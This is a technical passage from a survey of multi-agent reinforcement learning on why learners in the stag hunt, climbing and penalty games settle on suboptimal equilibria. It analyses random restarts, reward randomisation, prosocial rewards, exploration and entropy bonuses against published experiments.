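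In the stag hunt, both pure equilibria pass the test. Near (B,B) the expression is 6xy − 2(x + y), which is negative when x and y are small. Near (A,A), with s = 1 − x and t = 1 − y, it is 6st − (s + t), which is negative when s and t are small. The mixed equilibrium fails because the expression there is 6(x − 2/3)(y − 2/3), which is positive whenever both agents are on the same side of the threshold. So, by the theorem, agents that start near either pure equilibrium, stag or hare, converge to it.

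With exact gradients and small steps, the agents keep getting closer to an equilibrium as long as the expression for that equilibrium is negative. This guarantees convergence to (A,A) from anywhere within a quarter-circle of radius 0.47 around it, which covers 17% of the square, and to (B,B) from anywhere within a quarter-circle of radius 0.94, which covers 70%. The uniform starting point lies in the quarter-circle around (B,B), so agents that start there are guaranteed to reach the worse equilibrium.

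Giannou and colleagues state that their results depend on the basin in which learning starts. They argue that no stronger result is possible in a game with several equilibria without further assumptions. They add that noise can always push learners out of a basin, however close to the equilibrium learning starts. Their proofs cover policies stored as tables of probabilities, and they leave neural networks to later work.

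Such theorems leave open how likely an algorithm is to reach the region where they apply. Shcherbinin and colleagues define the basin-entry probability as the chance that an algorithm has reached this region for a preferred equilibrium by a fixed step. An algorithm designer can try to raise this probability, for example by making agents anticipate one another's learning, and then switch back to ordinary policy gradient to converge to the equilibrium.

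### Random restarts and randomised rewards

If the outcome depends on the starting point, an obvious remedy is to train many times from different random starts and keep the best result. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, show why this works badly when hunting alone is costly. Let ε be an agent's loss from deviating alone at the stag equilibrium, divided by its loss from deviating alone at the hare equilibrium. (This ε has nothing to do with the exploration rate.) Their first theorem states that if both starting probabilities are uniformly random and ε is below 1, policy gradient finds the stag equilibrium with probability at most

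(2ε + ε²) / (1 + 2ε + ε²)

This equals 1 − p², the chance that at least one agent starts above the threshold p = 1/(1 + ε), where stag becomes the better reply. The proof uses the fact that if neither agent starts above it, both slopes are negative and the agents are certain to end up hunting hare.

In the running game ε is 1/2, so the bound is 5/9, while the true basin for direct gradient steps is 2/9. The bound is loose because it counts every start with one agent above the threshold as a success, though many of those starts fail. It becomes looser relative to the basin as the risk grows. In Tang and colleagues' game, an agent's payoff is 4 if both agents hunt stag, 3 if it hunts hare while its partner hunts stag, and 1 if both hunt hare. They vary the payoff for hunting stag alone. At −5, the bound is 27% and the good basin covers 4.1% of starting points. At −100, the bound is 2.0% and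 the basin covers 0.019%.

They also trained agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. They tested payoffs of −5, −20, −50 and −100 for the lone hunter, with ten seeds each. The agents rarely reached the stag equilibrium, and they reached it less often as the payoff fell. This trend matches the theorem's prediction, although the setting differs slightly from the theorem's because the agents played ten rounds per episode and saw both actions from the previous round.

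Tang and colleagues conclude that the number of restarts needed for a fixed chance of success is at least proportional to 1/ε. Direct gradient steps need even more restarts, because the basin shrinks with ε². At a payoff of −100, the bound gives about 51 restarts for one expected success, while the actual basin size gives about 5,200. Restarting helps even less with networks that always start near uniform play, because every restart lands in the same basin.

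Their alternative is to randomise the rewards instead of the policies. The procedure has three steps:

1. Draw several altered versions of the game's payoffs at random.
2. Train a pair of agents on each version with ordinary policy gradient.
3. Evaluate every trained pair on the original payoffs, keep the best pair and, if necessary, train it further on the original game.

The last step works because the stag equilibrium is already stable in the original game, so agents that reach it by another route have no reason to leave.

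In a two-action game, we can calculate how often an altered version leads both agents to hunt the stag (action A). Suppose its four payoffs are drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. In a quarter of draws, A is better whatever the partner does, so both agents learn A. In another quarter, B is always better. In the third quarter, each agent does better by matching its partner, and since A and B are interchangeable in a random draw, half of these cases end at (A,A) on average. In the remaining quarter, each agent does better by choosing differently from its partner, so the pair doesn't settle on (A,A). Both agents therefore learn to hunt the stag in 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8 of draws, however dangerous hunting alone is in the original game.

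Tang and colleagues claim in their second theorem that N draws succeed with probability at least 1 − 0.6^N. This bound is slightly too high because they assume that agents whose slopes both start out positive will end at (A,A), which is false when the altered game rewards mismatches. The count above gives 1 − 0.625^N instead. The difference hardly matters in practice, since ten draws succeed more than 99% of the time under either formula.

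### Randomised rewards in larger games

Tang and colleagues also tested the method in games with many steps, using three seeds per experiment. In Monster-Hunt, two agents move on a five-by-five grid while a monster chases whichever is closer. Each agent gains 5 if they catch the monster together, an agent that meets it alone loses 2, and eating an apple earns 2. The researchers trained pairs of agents with different values for these three rewards, then trained the best pair further with the original values. The resulting agents met up and then hunted the monster together. They earned considerably more than agents trained with six other methods, including ordinary policy gradient, policy gradient with shared rewards, and two methods designed to improve exploration. The method also found a strong cooperative strategy in a version with three agents.

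In Escalation, two agents each receive a reward of 1 whenever they step onto a lit square together, and an agent that steps there alone receives a penalty of 0.9 times the number of joint steps so far. Agents trained with the penalty set to zero learned the best strategy without further training on the original rewards.

The third test was a simplified version of the online game Agar.io, in which players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. Two learning agents can surround small scripted cells together, but the larger agent can also eat its partner. Losing mass reduces an agent's reward in the standard version but not in the aggressive version. The table gives the average reward, with the average number of cooperative catches per episode in brackets.

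| Training method | Standard version | Aggressive version |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient with a bonus for unfamiliar states | 2.8 (1.3) | 3.2 (0.0) |
| Many policy-gradient runs in parallel | 3.8 (1.9) | 3.3 (0.0) |
| Best pair from randomised rewards | 3.8 (2.2) | 6.0 (1.6) |
| The same, with further training on the original rewards | 4.3 (2.0) | 8.9 (2.0) |

The improvement in the standard version is modest. Parallel runs on the original rewards already produced nearly as much cooperation, so the abstract's claim that standard algorithms "always converge" to one suboptimal equilibrium is too strong. The improvement in the aggressive version is large, but part of it comes from a quirk in the rewards. An agent loses nothing when its partner eats part of it, and the partner gains, so the agents learned to take turns letting each other eat part of them.

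Ordinary training also failed differently in the standard version than in the stag hunt. The agents first learned to hunt and sometimes cooperated. Then one happened to eat the other, received a large bonus and became more aggressive, and eventually both kept their distance. Cooperation broke down because attacking a nearby partner earned a large reward, whereas in the matrix game an agent that deviates from joint hunting always lowers its own reward.

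A collection of trained pairs can also be used to train a single agent that learns more than one strategy and uses whichever suits its partner. Tang and colleagues trained a new Monster-Hunt agent against a mixture of the strategies they had found, then tested it with partners it hadn't met. With a partner that tried to hunt jointly, it averaged 20.9 joint catches and 3.3 apples per episode. With a partner that only ate apples, it averaged 2.7 joint catches and 13.6 apples.

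### Giving weight to the partner's reward

Randomised rewards find the good equilibrium by searching. Peysakhovich and Lerer instead change the reward in one particular direction. In their scheme an agent maximises

(1 − α) · own reward + α · partner's reward

where α = 0 is selfish and α = 0.5 counts both equally. The good basin grows with either agent's α, and they prove that beyond some value, which depends on the payoffs, one such agent is enough to lead both to the stag from every starting point at which both still randomise.

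In the running game, it is easier to write the objective as own reward plus w times the partner's reward, where w = α/(1 − α). The agent then values the four outcomes as follows:

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 4 + 4w | 3w |
| Agent plays B | 3 | 2 + 2w |

Against a partner that picks actions uniformly at random, A averages (4 + 7w)/2 and B averages (5 + 2w)/2. Both average 2.7 at w = 0.2, which corresponds to α = 1/6. If both agents use this weight, the threshold falls from two-thirds to one-half, and the good basin for direct gradient steps grows from 2/9 to 1/2. If both count the partner's reward fully (w = 1), the threshold is 1/6 and the good basin covers 94% of starting points.

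If only one agent changes, it needs a larger weight, because it also has to draw a selfish partner towards the stag. From a uniform start, direct gradient steps lead to the stag only if w exceeds 0.44. With w = 1 for agent 1 and a step size of 0.1, agent 1's slope is 6y − 1, so its probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.7 in one step, while agent 2's falls to 0.45. Because 0.7 is above two-thirds, agent 2's slope is now positive, and the same feedback that led two selfish agents to the hare raises both agents' probabilities of A.

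In Peysakhovich and Lerer's policy gradient experiments on the two-player matrix game, one prosocial agent, which weighed both agents' rewards equally, also helped almost as much as two. The effect depends on the game, however. A single prosocial agent helped little in a five-by-five grid version of the stag hunt where, as in Monster-Hunt, the stag chases the nearer agent. The agent being chased tends to run into the stag before its partner arrives, so it learns to avoid the stag even if it cares about its partner. A single prosocial agent helped more in Harvest, where a young plant gives a reward of 1 to the agent that picks it and a mature plant gives 2 to both agents. Agents that move at random often pick mature plants by accident, so they soon learn that waiting brings a higher reward.

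Harvest also offers a test of the feedback explanation outside matrix games. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that the share of a plant's life spent young does not affect the payoff at either equilibrium. It does change what random policies earn and influences which equilibrium the agents learn. This is what one would expect if early rewards against unskilled partners decide the outcome.

With more players, the remedy weakens. In a star-shaped network where four agents each play only with a central fifth, making the central agent prosocial greatly increased joint hunting. When all five played with one another, a single agent had little influence. Prosociality did least in the weak-link game, where five players each choose an effort e from 0 to 5 and receive

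M · (lowest effort in the group) − e

for some multiplier M. All choosing 5 is the best equilibrium, but coordination on it was poor even when M was high and every agent was prosocial.

The averages against random partners show why. Raising one's effort from 4 to 5 helps only if all four others choose 5, which happens once in 1,296 rounds on average if they choose uniformly at random. The last unit of effort reduces the agent's reward by 1, so it raises the average reward only if M exceeds 1,296. For an agent that gives equal weight to its own reward and the group average, each unit of effort reduces the weighted reward by 0.6 instead of 1. This lowers the required M to about 780, but it doesn't make four random partners any more likely to choose 5.

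## Averaging over teammates' exploratory actions

Two agents that share a reward can both start out favouring the worse equilibrium only if the game has a third action. Claus and Boutilier published two small three-action games in which this happens, and researchers still use both to test new algorithms.

### The climbing game

In the climbing game, both agents receive the number in the cell:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
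|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays B | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays C | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The pure equilibria are (A,A), with a reward of 11, and (B,B), with a reward of 7. (C,C) is not an equilibrium, because agent 2 can raise the reward from 5 to 6 by switching to B.

Against a partner that chooses uniformly at random, the three actions have these averages:

| Action | Agent 1's average | Agent 2's average |
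|---|---|---|
| A | −6.33 | −6.33 |
| B | −7.67 | −5.67 |
| C | 3.67 | 1.67 |

C wins by a wide margin for both agents, although it belongs to neither equilibrium and never pays more than 6. From there the agents reach the second-best equilibrium in three steps:

1. Both agents shift to C and receive 5.
2. Agent 2 now faces a partner that mostly plays C. B pays 6 against C, so agent 2 moves to B.
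3. Agent 1 now faces a partner that mostly plays B. B pays 7 against B and C pays only 6, so agent 1 moves to B as well.

Exploration delays the second and third steps. Suppose both agents choose epsilon-greedily, so that each plays its highest-valued action with probability 1 − 2ε/3 and each of the other two with probability ε/3. Agent 2's move to B raises its average reward only once ε is below 0.12. At higher rates, agent 1 explores A so often that the penalty of −30 outweighs the extra reward of 1. Agent 1's move to B raises its own average only once ε is below about 0.08. Claus and Boutilier note more generally that simultaneous exploration may have to become rare before the next step looks worthwhile. By then the learning rate has fallen too, so the agents need more experience to correct their early estimates.

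At (B,B), the agents still try A from time to time, but almost never together. If ε is 0.05, each agent picks A in one round in 60, and both do so in one round in 3,600. When an agent tries A, its partner is 58 times as likely to play B, which gives a penalty of −30, as to play A, which gives a reward of 11. The agent's estimate for A therefore settles near −29, even though each agent would gain 4 if both moved to A.

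(A,A) remains stable under more exploration than (B,B). If both agents already favoured A, A would remain each agent's best reply for any ε up to about 0.52. The agents still miss (A,A) because they first shift to C, and the only profitable move from (C,C) is to B.

With a third agent, the agents can stop improving even earlier. In the three-agent version that Christianos and colleagues use, C is again each agent's best action when its partners act uniformly at random. All three playing C gives a reward of 5, which agent 2 can raise to 6 by switching to B. But if agent 1 then switches to B too, the reward drops to 0, because B gives 7 only when all three choose it. No agent can raise the reward above 6 by switching alone, so none has a reason to switch.

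### The penalty game

The second game has two equally good equilibria and a variable penalty k for mixing them up:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 10 | 0 | k |
| Agent 1 plays B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays C | k | 0 | 10 |

(Some later papers swap the positions of k and 10, which only relabels one agent's actions.)

The equilibria (A,A) and (C,C) each give a reward of 10, while the equilibrium (B,B) gives only 2. Against a uniformly random partner, A and C both average (10 + k)/3 and B averages 2/3, so B is the best reply when k is below −8. At k = −100, A and C average −30.

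A large penalty can matter even when the partner's play is far from uniform. Suppose k is −100 and the partner plays only A and C. If it plays each more than one time in eleven, B is still the best reply, even though its payoff is zero.

### Claus and Boutilier's experiments

Claus and Boutilier had pairs of Q-learners play such games repeatedly. The learners chose actions by Boltzmann exploration with a falling temperature. Claus and Boutilier compared independent learners with joint-action learners.

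They began with a two-action game that pays 10 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. If the agents explored uniformly forever, each independent learner's estimates would settle at 5 for both actions. With Boltzmann exploration, small chance differences between the estimates grew, and the pairs soon coordinated. Over 100 trials, independent learners reached each equilibrium about half the time. Joint-action learners were slightly more likely to be coordinated after a given number of rounds.

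Joint-action learners have much more information than independent learners, but averaging their joint values over their beliefs about the partner gives them roughly the same values that independent learners estimate from their rewards. In the climbing game, a joint-action learner that assigns equal probability to each of its partner's actions values A at −6.33, even though it has learned that (A,A) gives a reward of 11.

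In the penalty game, Claus and Boutilier varied k from −100 to 0 and measured how often pairs reached one of the two best equilibria, again over 100 trials and at two cooling rates. Pairs did so more often as k approached 0. With a mild penalty, a few lucky rounds can make A or C look good to both agents at the right moment. At −100, they considered convergence to (B,B) virtually certain. Their published curves show joint-action learners, but they report the same general pattern for independent learners.

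For the climbing game, they plotted each agent's action probabilities over 2,500 rounds. The curves follow the three steps above. Both agents settle on C, agent 2 moves to B, and after a delay agent 1 moves to B too. The delay is a particular problem for joint-action learners because by the time agent 2 switches, agent 1 has seen it play C for hundreds of rounds and needs a lot of contrary evidence before its belief changes. In early trials, basing beliefs only on recent rounds helped. They also proposed exploration rules that favour actions with a high best-case reward, an early form of optimistic learning.

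### Relative overgeneralization

This failure is usually called relative overgeneralization. Agents prefer an action that does fairly well against many partner actions over one that does best against the right partner action. In the climbing game, for example, C has a higher average reward than A, but its best possible reward is 6, compared with 11 for A.

Christianos and colleagues credit the term to R. Paul Wiegand's 2004 work *An Analysis of Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms*. These algorithms evolve separate populations of parts and score each part by combining it with parts from the other populations, so a part that works fairly well with most partners can outscore a part that works extremely well with only one. Liviu Panait, Sean Luke and their colleagues addressed the problem in reinforcement learning with "lenient" agents, which ignore many of the low rewards they receive early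 on.

As in the stag hunt, an action's higher average reward is enough to explain why an ordinary learner chooses it. The learner doesn't have to be timid, though some descriptions make it sound that way. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, attributes the failure to agents that adapt "too cautiously" to noisy partners.

*Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems* (Fulda and Ventura, 2007) defines a closely related idea, action shadowing. An agent keeps one value per action, although its reward depends on everyone's actions, so each value mixes rewards from good and bad combinations. An action shadows a joint outcome if the agent rates that action highest and every combination containing it gives a lower reward than the outcome. Early in training on the climbing game, C shadows both (A,A) and (B,B), since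 no combination containing C gives a reward above 6.

*Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) instead uses the worst case to define a shadowed equilibrium. Another joint policy shadows an equilibrium if some deviation by one agent from the equilibrium yields a lower reward than every such deviation from the other policy. In the climbing game, (C,C) shadows both (A,A) and (B,B), because a deviation by one agent from either equilibrium can yield −30, while the worst such deviation from (C,C) yields 0.

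This definition doesn't always predict what an ordinary learner will do. In the penalty game, (B,B) shadows (A,A) for any negative k, because one agent deviating from (A,A) can reduce the reward to k, while one agent deviating from (B,B) always reduces it to 0. But if the partner chooses actions uniformly at random, B has a higher average reward than A only when k is below −8. At k = −5, for example, A averages 1.67 and B only 0.67, so an agent that maximises its average reward moves away from B.

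### Exploration can undo what a pair has learned

Matignon and colleagues distinguish shadowed equilibria from what they call the alter-exploration problem. An exploratory action by one agent changes the rewards its partners receive. A partner cannot distinguish a change in the agent's policy from a single exploratory action. If the partner adapts too quickly, it disturbs the first agent in turn, and the group can lose a good joint policy it had learned.

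A single round can start this process in the penalty game. Suppose k is −100, both agents have settled on A, and agent 1 values A at 10 and B at 0. If agent 2 then explores C, agent 1 receives −100, and with a learning rate of 0.1 its estimate for A falls from 10 to −1. B now has the higher estimate, so agent 1 switches to B even though agent 2's policy has not changed.

If agent 1 happens to try A again while agent 2 still plays A, its estimate for A rises to 0.1 and it returns to A. Until then, agent 2 receives 0 whenever it plays A against agent 1's B, so its estimate for A shrinks by a tenth each time. If agent 2 explores B before agent 1 returns to A, it receives 2 and may soon prefer B, in which case the pair ends up at (B,B).

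A lower learning rate helps with this problem. At 0.01, one penalty would lower agent 1's estimate only from 10 to 8.9. But a lower rate doesn't reduce relative overgeneralization, because it makes the agent's estimates track each action's average reward more closely, and early in training B has the higher average.

The problem grows with the number of agents. If each of n agents explores with probability ε, the chance that at least one of them explores is

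1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

With ten agents that each explore in 5% of rounds, at least one explores in about 40% of rounds. For any one agent, the chance that at least one of the other nine explores is 37%. Suppose a joint action gives a reward of 10 when everyone takes part and −100 otherwise. An agent that does its part then receives about −31 on average, even if all nine partners have already learned the joint action. That is as bad as playing A against a single random partner in the penalty game.

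Matignon and colleagues therefore set each agent's exploration rate according to how much total exploration they were willing to accept from the group. In a simulated surface of 270 actuators that push an object towards a target, each agent explored with probability 0.0005, so the chance that at least one explored was about 13%. They also point out that only the agents that affect one another matter. At most 16 actuators could act on the object at once, so the problem was easier than it would have been if all 270 had affected one another.

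### Two equally good equilibria

Agents can also fail because two equilibria are equally good and each agent picks a different one. Matignon and colleagues call this the Pareto-selection problem and, like Fulda and Ventura, distinguish it from action shadowing. In the climbing game, agents miss the best equilibrium even though no other is equally good. The penalty game has both problems, but setting k to 0 removes the penalty and leaves only the choice between (A,A) and (C,C).

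Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, tested nine algorithms on this game at five values of k. Each episode had 25 rounds, so playing an optimal pair throughout earns 250 and playing (B,B) earns 50. When the agents shared one network, all nine algorithms scored within a fraction of a point of 250 at k = 0, and 50 at k = −25, −50, −75 and −100. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) cites these scores as evidence of relative overgeneralization. The result at k = 0 strengthens that reading, because the agents also had to coordinate on one of two equally good equilibria there, and they did so every time.

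Friends Q-learning, whose agents always assume that their partner will choose the best matching action, fails in the opposite way. Christianos and colleagues found that it reached the best equilibrium in both versions of the climbing game, but in the penalty game its agents sometimes picked different optimal equilibria and received −100. The assumption was reasonable, but it didn't determine whether an agent should play A or C.

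### How much exploration the best pair tolerates

An epsilon-greedy agent's partner is uniformly random only when ε is 1. As ε falls, the partner's favourite action matters more, and an optimal pair can eventually sustain itself. Suppose both agents favour A in the penalty game. Then A averages

10(1 − 2ε/3) + kε/3

and B averages 2ε/3. A is the better reply if ε is below 30/(22 − k).

| Penalty k | Average of A against a uniform partner | (A,A) is a mutual best reply if ε is |
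|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | any value |
| −8 | 0.7 | below 1 |
| −25 | −5.0 | below 0.64 |
| −50 | −13.3 | below 0.42 |
| −75 | −21.7 | below 0.31 |
| −100 | −30.0 | below 0.25 |

For k below −8, (B,B) is a mutual best reply at every ε. So if two agents start with ε at 1 and lower it gradually, (B,B) is the only equilibrium at first. By the time the better equilibria become stable, both agents have been favouring B for a long time.

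In Papoudakis and colleagues' independent Q-learning runs, ε fell linearly from 1 to 0.05 over the first 50,000 rounds. At k = −100, it fell below 0.25 after nearly 40,000 rounds, or almost 1,600 episodes. Lowering ε further does not lead agents that favour B by then to switch to A, because even at the final value of 0.05, an agent whose partner favours B averages −1.5 from A and 1.9 from B.

These thresholds show when an optimal pair could be stable, but not whether the agents will find it. To do so, both agents would have to start favouring A, or both C, at about the same time. With ε below 0.25, an agent that favours B tries A in less than one round in twelve, and its partner is usually playing B when it does.

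### What a replay buffer adds

Deep Q-learning agents usually store past rounds in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. This reduces the correlation between successive training examples, but the agent also learns from rewards it earned with partners whose behaviour has since changed. Papoudakis and colleagues argue that this outdated experience limits independent Q-learning in tasks that need close coordination.

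The old samples matter most for actions that an agent now rarely takes. With the settings in that study, the buffer could hold 5,000 episodes, or 125,000 rounds of a matrix game. Suppose an agent in the penalty game has favoured B from the start. When the buffer first fills up, the agent's exploration rate has been 0.05 for the last 75,000 rounds, but seven-eighths of its experience with A comes from the first 50,000, when both agents explored much more. If its partner switched to A at that point, the agent's estimate for A would still mostly reflect the partner's earlier random play and preference for B.

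However, the buffer cannot be the main cause of the failure. In this example, all the rounds from the high-exploration period had left the buffer by round 175,000, and training continued for another 75,000 rounds. The benchmark's policy-gradient methods (apart from one that reuses old samples) have no replay buffer, and with shared networks they too scored 50 at every penalty of −25 or lower.

In the climbing game, the buffer may explain a smaller effect. When each agent had its own network, independent Q-learning scored exactly 150 in the benchmark, or 6 per round. The agents had stopped at the second step of the climb, with agent 1 on C and agent 2 on B. If agent 1's averages were exact, it should still move to B at the final ε of 0.05. But the move would raise its average reward by only about 0.4 in a game with penalties of −30, so a few old samples or a small error in the network's estimates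 could hide the gain.

Some runs in the climbing game did better than the averages predict. With a shared network, independent Q-learning scored 195 on average over five runs. The reported mean and spread match two runs at the best equilibrium, two at (C,C) and one at (B,B). The first shift towards C is therefore a strong tendency, but sampling noise, function approximation or the shared network can sometimes overcome it.

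### Success where the averages predict failure

Christianos and colleagues tested two actor-critic methods with centralised critics, MAPPO (a multi-agent version of PPO) and MAA2C (a multi-agent version of advantage actor-critic). In the penalty game with k = −100, both reached an optimal equilibrium, even though actions A and C average −30 against a partner choosing uniformly at random and B averages 0.67. In the climbing game, both still settled on a suboptimal outcome. The paper does not explain the difference.

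In the earlier benchmark, the same two algorithms had scored 50 at the same penalty, whether or not the agents shared a network. The two studies share several authors and a code base, so the difference may come from the training settings. Papoudakis and colleagues kept the entropy coefficient at 0.001 for both algorithms. Christianos and colleagues preferred a large coefficient that shrinks during training. For their own algorithms it fell from 4 to 0.1 in this game, but they do not list the values for MAPPO and MAA2C. They also chose settings based on results over five seeds, whereas the benchmark tuned each algorithm on one matrix game and reused those settings for the others.

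One might expect a larger entropy bonus to make things worse, since it keeps the partner close to uniform for longer. But comparing A with B leaves out the choice between A and C. If the partner plays A with probability p and C with probability q, then at k = −100 A's advantage over C is

(10p − 100q) − (10q − 100p) = 110(p − q)

A partner that leans slightly towards A therefore gives the agent a strong reason to prefer A to C. If both agents lean the same way, they reinforce each other's preference. But both are also shifting from A and C to B, so the outcome depends on which process is faster.

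Under replicator dynamics, a shared initial lean towards A can lead both agents to (A,A). Suppose both start by playing A 40% of the time, B 33% and C 27%. A averages −23 at first, far below B, so its probability falls. C's probability falls much faster, which reduces the risk of the penalty. Once C has almost vanished, A is better than B as long as the partner plays A more than one time in six. Both agents still play A about 35% of the time at that point, so its probability rises again and they end at (A,A). If they had started with exactly equal probabilities of A and C, they would have ended at (B,B).

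An entropy bonus gives such a lean more time to grow, because it stops A and C from disappearing. Suppose the agents maximise their average reward plus a coefficient times their entropy. At k = −100, we can calculate that treating A and C alike is unstable for coefficients between about 0.4 and 25, in the game's own reward units, so any small lean the agents share grows. If the coefficient then shrinks slowly, the pair moves smoothly to (A,A) or (C,C). The benchmark's coefficient of 0.001 is far below this range, and it remains below even after allowing for the benchmark's reward rescaling, which would multiply the effective coefficient by roughly 40 under random play.

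In the climbing game, by contrast, the payoffs rather than chance determine which actions the agents come to favour. While agent 1 mostly plays C, agent 2 gets 6 from B and 0 from A, so the feedback favours B and leads the agents towards the equilibrium that pays 7. This would explain why the same two algorithms succeed in one game and fail in the other.

Other results fit this account. When each agent had its own network, the benchmark's scores at k = −25 match one successful run in five for MAPPO and two in five for MAA2C. At that penalty, the pull towards B is weaker relative to the feedback between A and C, so a chance lean should succeed more often. Matignon and colleagues also found that independent Q-learners playing the penalty game at k = −100 reached an optimal pair in 0% to 96.6% of 1,000 trials, depending only on how the temperature fell. The fastest cooling gave 0%, as one would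 expect if a shared lean needs time to grow. However, those agents used a learning rate of 0.9, so their estimates mostly reflected the latest reward rather than an average, which may have helped them in a different way.

No experiment has established this explanation for MAPPO and MAA2C. The calculation assumes exact average rewards, and Christianos and colleagues report no comparison in which only the entropy coefficient changes. A direct test would run both algorithms on the penalty game, first with a fixed coefficient of 0.001 and then with a large one that shrinks during training, keeping everything else the same.

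## Entropy bonuses and falling temperatures

An entropy bonus rewards agents for continuing to act randomly, and hunting the stag looks like a poor choice when a partner acts randomly. Designers who add a bonus to encourage exploration might therefore be causing the failure they want to avoid. In the penalty game, however, a large bonus that shrinks during training may help agents find a good equilibrium. The stag hunt is small enough that we can calculate the effect of a bonus of any size.

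### The regularised objective and its fixed point

Let x and y again be the probabilities with which agents 1 and 2 play A. With an entropy bonus, agent 1 maximises

V₁(x, y) + t · H(x), where H(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x)

and t is the coefficient of the bonus. The slope of this objective in x is

3y − 2 − t · log(x / (1 − x))

The first part, 3y − 2, comes from the reward, as before. The rest comes from the bonus and pulls x towards 1/2. At x = 1/2 the logarithm is zero, so the bonus has no effect on the first step from a uniform start. With a step size of 0.1, both agents move from 0.5 to 0.45 whether t is 0 or 1. The second step takes them to 0.385 if t is 0 and to 0.405 if t is 1, so the bonus only slows a move towards B that the reward has already started.

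Setting the slope to zero and solving for x gives

x = 1 / (1 + exp(−(3y − 2)/t))

This is Boltzmann choice at temperature t, applied to the average rewards of A and B. The entropy coefficient therefore equals the temperature when both are in the game's reward units. A pair of policies that satisfies this equation for both agents is a quantal response equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán points out that it is also a Nash equilibrium of a different game, in which the payoffs include the bonus.

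If both agents use the same t, they must also play A equally often. Suppose x were larger than y. Agent 2 would then face the partner that plays A more often, so its own smoothed reply would contain more A than agent 1's, which contradicts the assumption. One equation therefore covers both agents:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(3p − 2)/t))

Solving it numerically gives these probabilities of A:

| Temperature t | Lower fixed point | Middle fixed point (unstable) | Upper fixed point |
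|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.47 | none | none |
| 2 | 0.40 | none | none |
| 1 | 0.20 | none | none |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | none | none |
| 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| 0.2 | below 0.001 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | below 0.001 | 0.69 | above 0.999 |

To find where the upper fixed point disappears, rearrange the equation:

t = (3p − 2) / log(p / (1 − p))

For p above 2/3, the right-hand side has a maximum of about 0.321, at p = 0.878. At temperatures above this maximum, there is no fixed point near the stag equilibrium.

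### Cooling from a high temperature

Agents that start at a high temperature and cool slowly follow the lower fixed point to (B,B). They play A 47% of the time at a temperature of 5, 20% at 1 and 2% at 0.5. By 0.321, when the upper fixed point appears, they play A about 0.2% of the time.

Changing the cooling schedule does not help. If an agent's partner plays A less than two-thirds of the time, A has the lower average reward, so Boltzmann choice gives it a probability below one half at any temperature. Two agents that start at one half therefore never rise above it. The entropy bonus can pull them back towards one half, but they would need to exceed two-thirds for A to have the higher average reward.

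When both agents play A with probability p, each earns 3p² − p + 2 on average. As the temperature falls, this average drops from 2.25 under uniform play to about 1.92 at a temperature of 1, then rises to 2 at (B,B). Two agents that kept choosing uniformly at random would therefore earn more than two that finished learning.

Convergence theorems for regularised learning are compatible with this outcome. Cen, Chen and Chi (2022), in *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games*, study agents that start from uniform policies and all update at once by

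new π(a) ∝ π(a)^(1 − ηt) · exp(η r(a))

where r(a) is the action's average reward against the partners' current policies and η is the learning rate. The first factor pulls the policy back towards uniform, and the second shifts it towards better actions. They bound the number of steps needed to get close to a quantal response equilibrium, and the bound does not grow with the number of actions. Their "global convergence" does not mean convergence to the best equilibrium, however. In the stag hunt, each update from a uniform start leaves A with a probability below one half, so these agents reach the lower fixed point.

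An entropy bonus can also cause a failure that would not otherwise occur. If both agents start with the same probability of A, the middle fixed point separates starting policies that lead to the stag from those that lead to the hare. This dividing line is at 2/3 without a bonus and at 0.81 with the temperature fixed at 0.3. Two agents that start with a probability of 0.75 would therefore learn to hunt the stag without a bonus, but the hare at that temperature.

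### A temporary rise in exploration

The effect is largest for agents that have already learned to cooperate. Suppose a pair at (A,A) slowly raises its temperature from 0.1. At 0.3 both agents still play A 94% of the time, and at 0.32 about 89%. At 0.33 the upper fixed point no longer exists, and the agents play A less and less until they choose it only 0.2% of the time. Lowering the temperature again does not return them to (A,A), because the lower fixed point exists at every temperature and the agents now follow it to (B,B).

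The upper fixed point disappears in a saddle-node bifurcation, in which a stable and an unstable fixed point move toward each other, merge and vanish. The outcome also depends on past temperatures, an effect called hysteresis. At a temperature of 0.2, a pair may be hunting either stag or hare, depending on whether its temperature has ever been too high.

Leonardos and Piliouras analyse this process for smooth Q-learning, a continuous-time version of Q-learning with Boltzmann choice. In the running game, their rule for agent 1 is

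(rate of change of x) / (x(1 − x)) = β(3y − 2) − α · log(x / (1 − x))

where β sets how quickly the agent adapts to rewards and α how quickly it forgets. With α = 0, this is replicator dynamics. The rule has the same fixed points as the entropy bonus, with α/β as the temperature. They prove that in potential games, a class that includes the stag hunt, such learners always converge to the set of quantal response equilibria, even if each agent has its own temperature.

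They then consider the surface formed by the equilibria at every combination of the two agents' temperatures. In stag hunts like the running game, this surface has two separate pieces, because at every equilibrium both agents play A either less than half the time or more than two-thirds of the time. If agent 2 plays A less than two-thirds of the time, agent 1's smoothed reply is to play A less than half the time, and agent 2's reply to that is also to play A less than half the time. If agent 2 plays A more than two-thirds of the time at equilibrium, agent 1 must do so too, since agent 2 would otherwise prefer B. Very high temperatures lead to near-uniform play, which belongs to the piece where both agents play A less than half the time.

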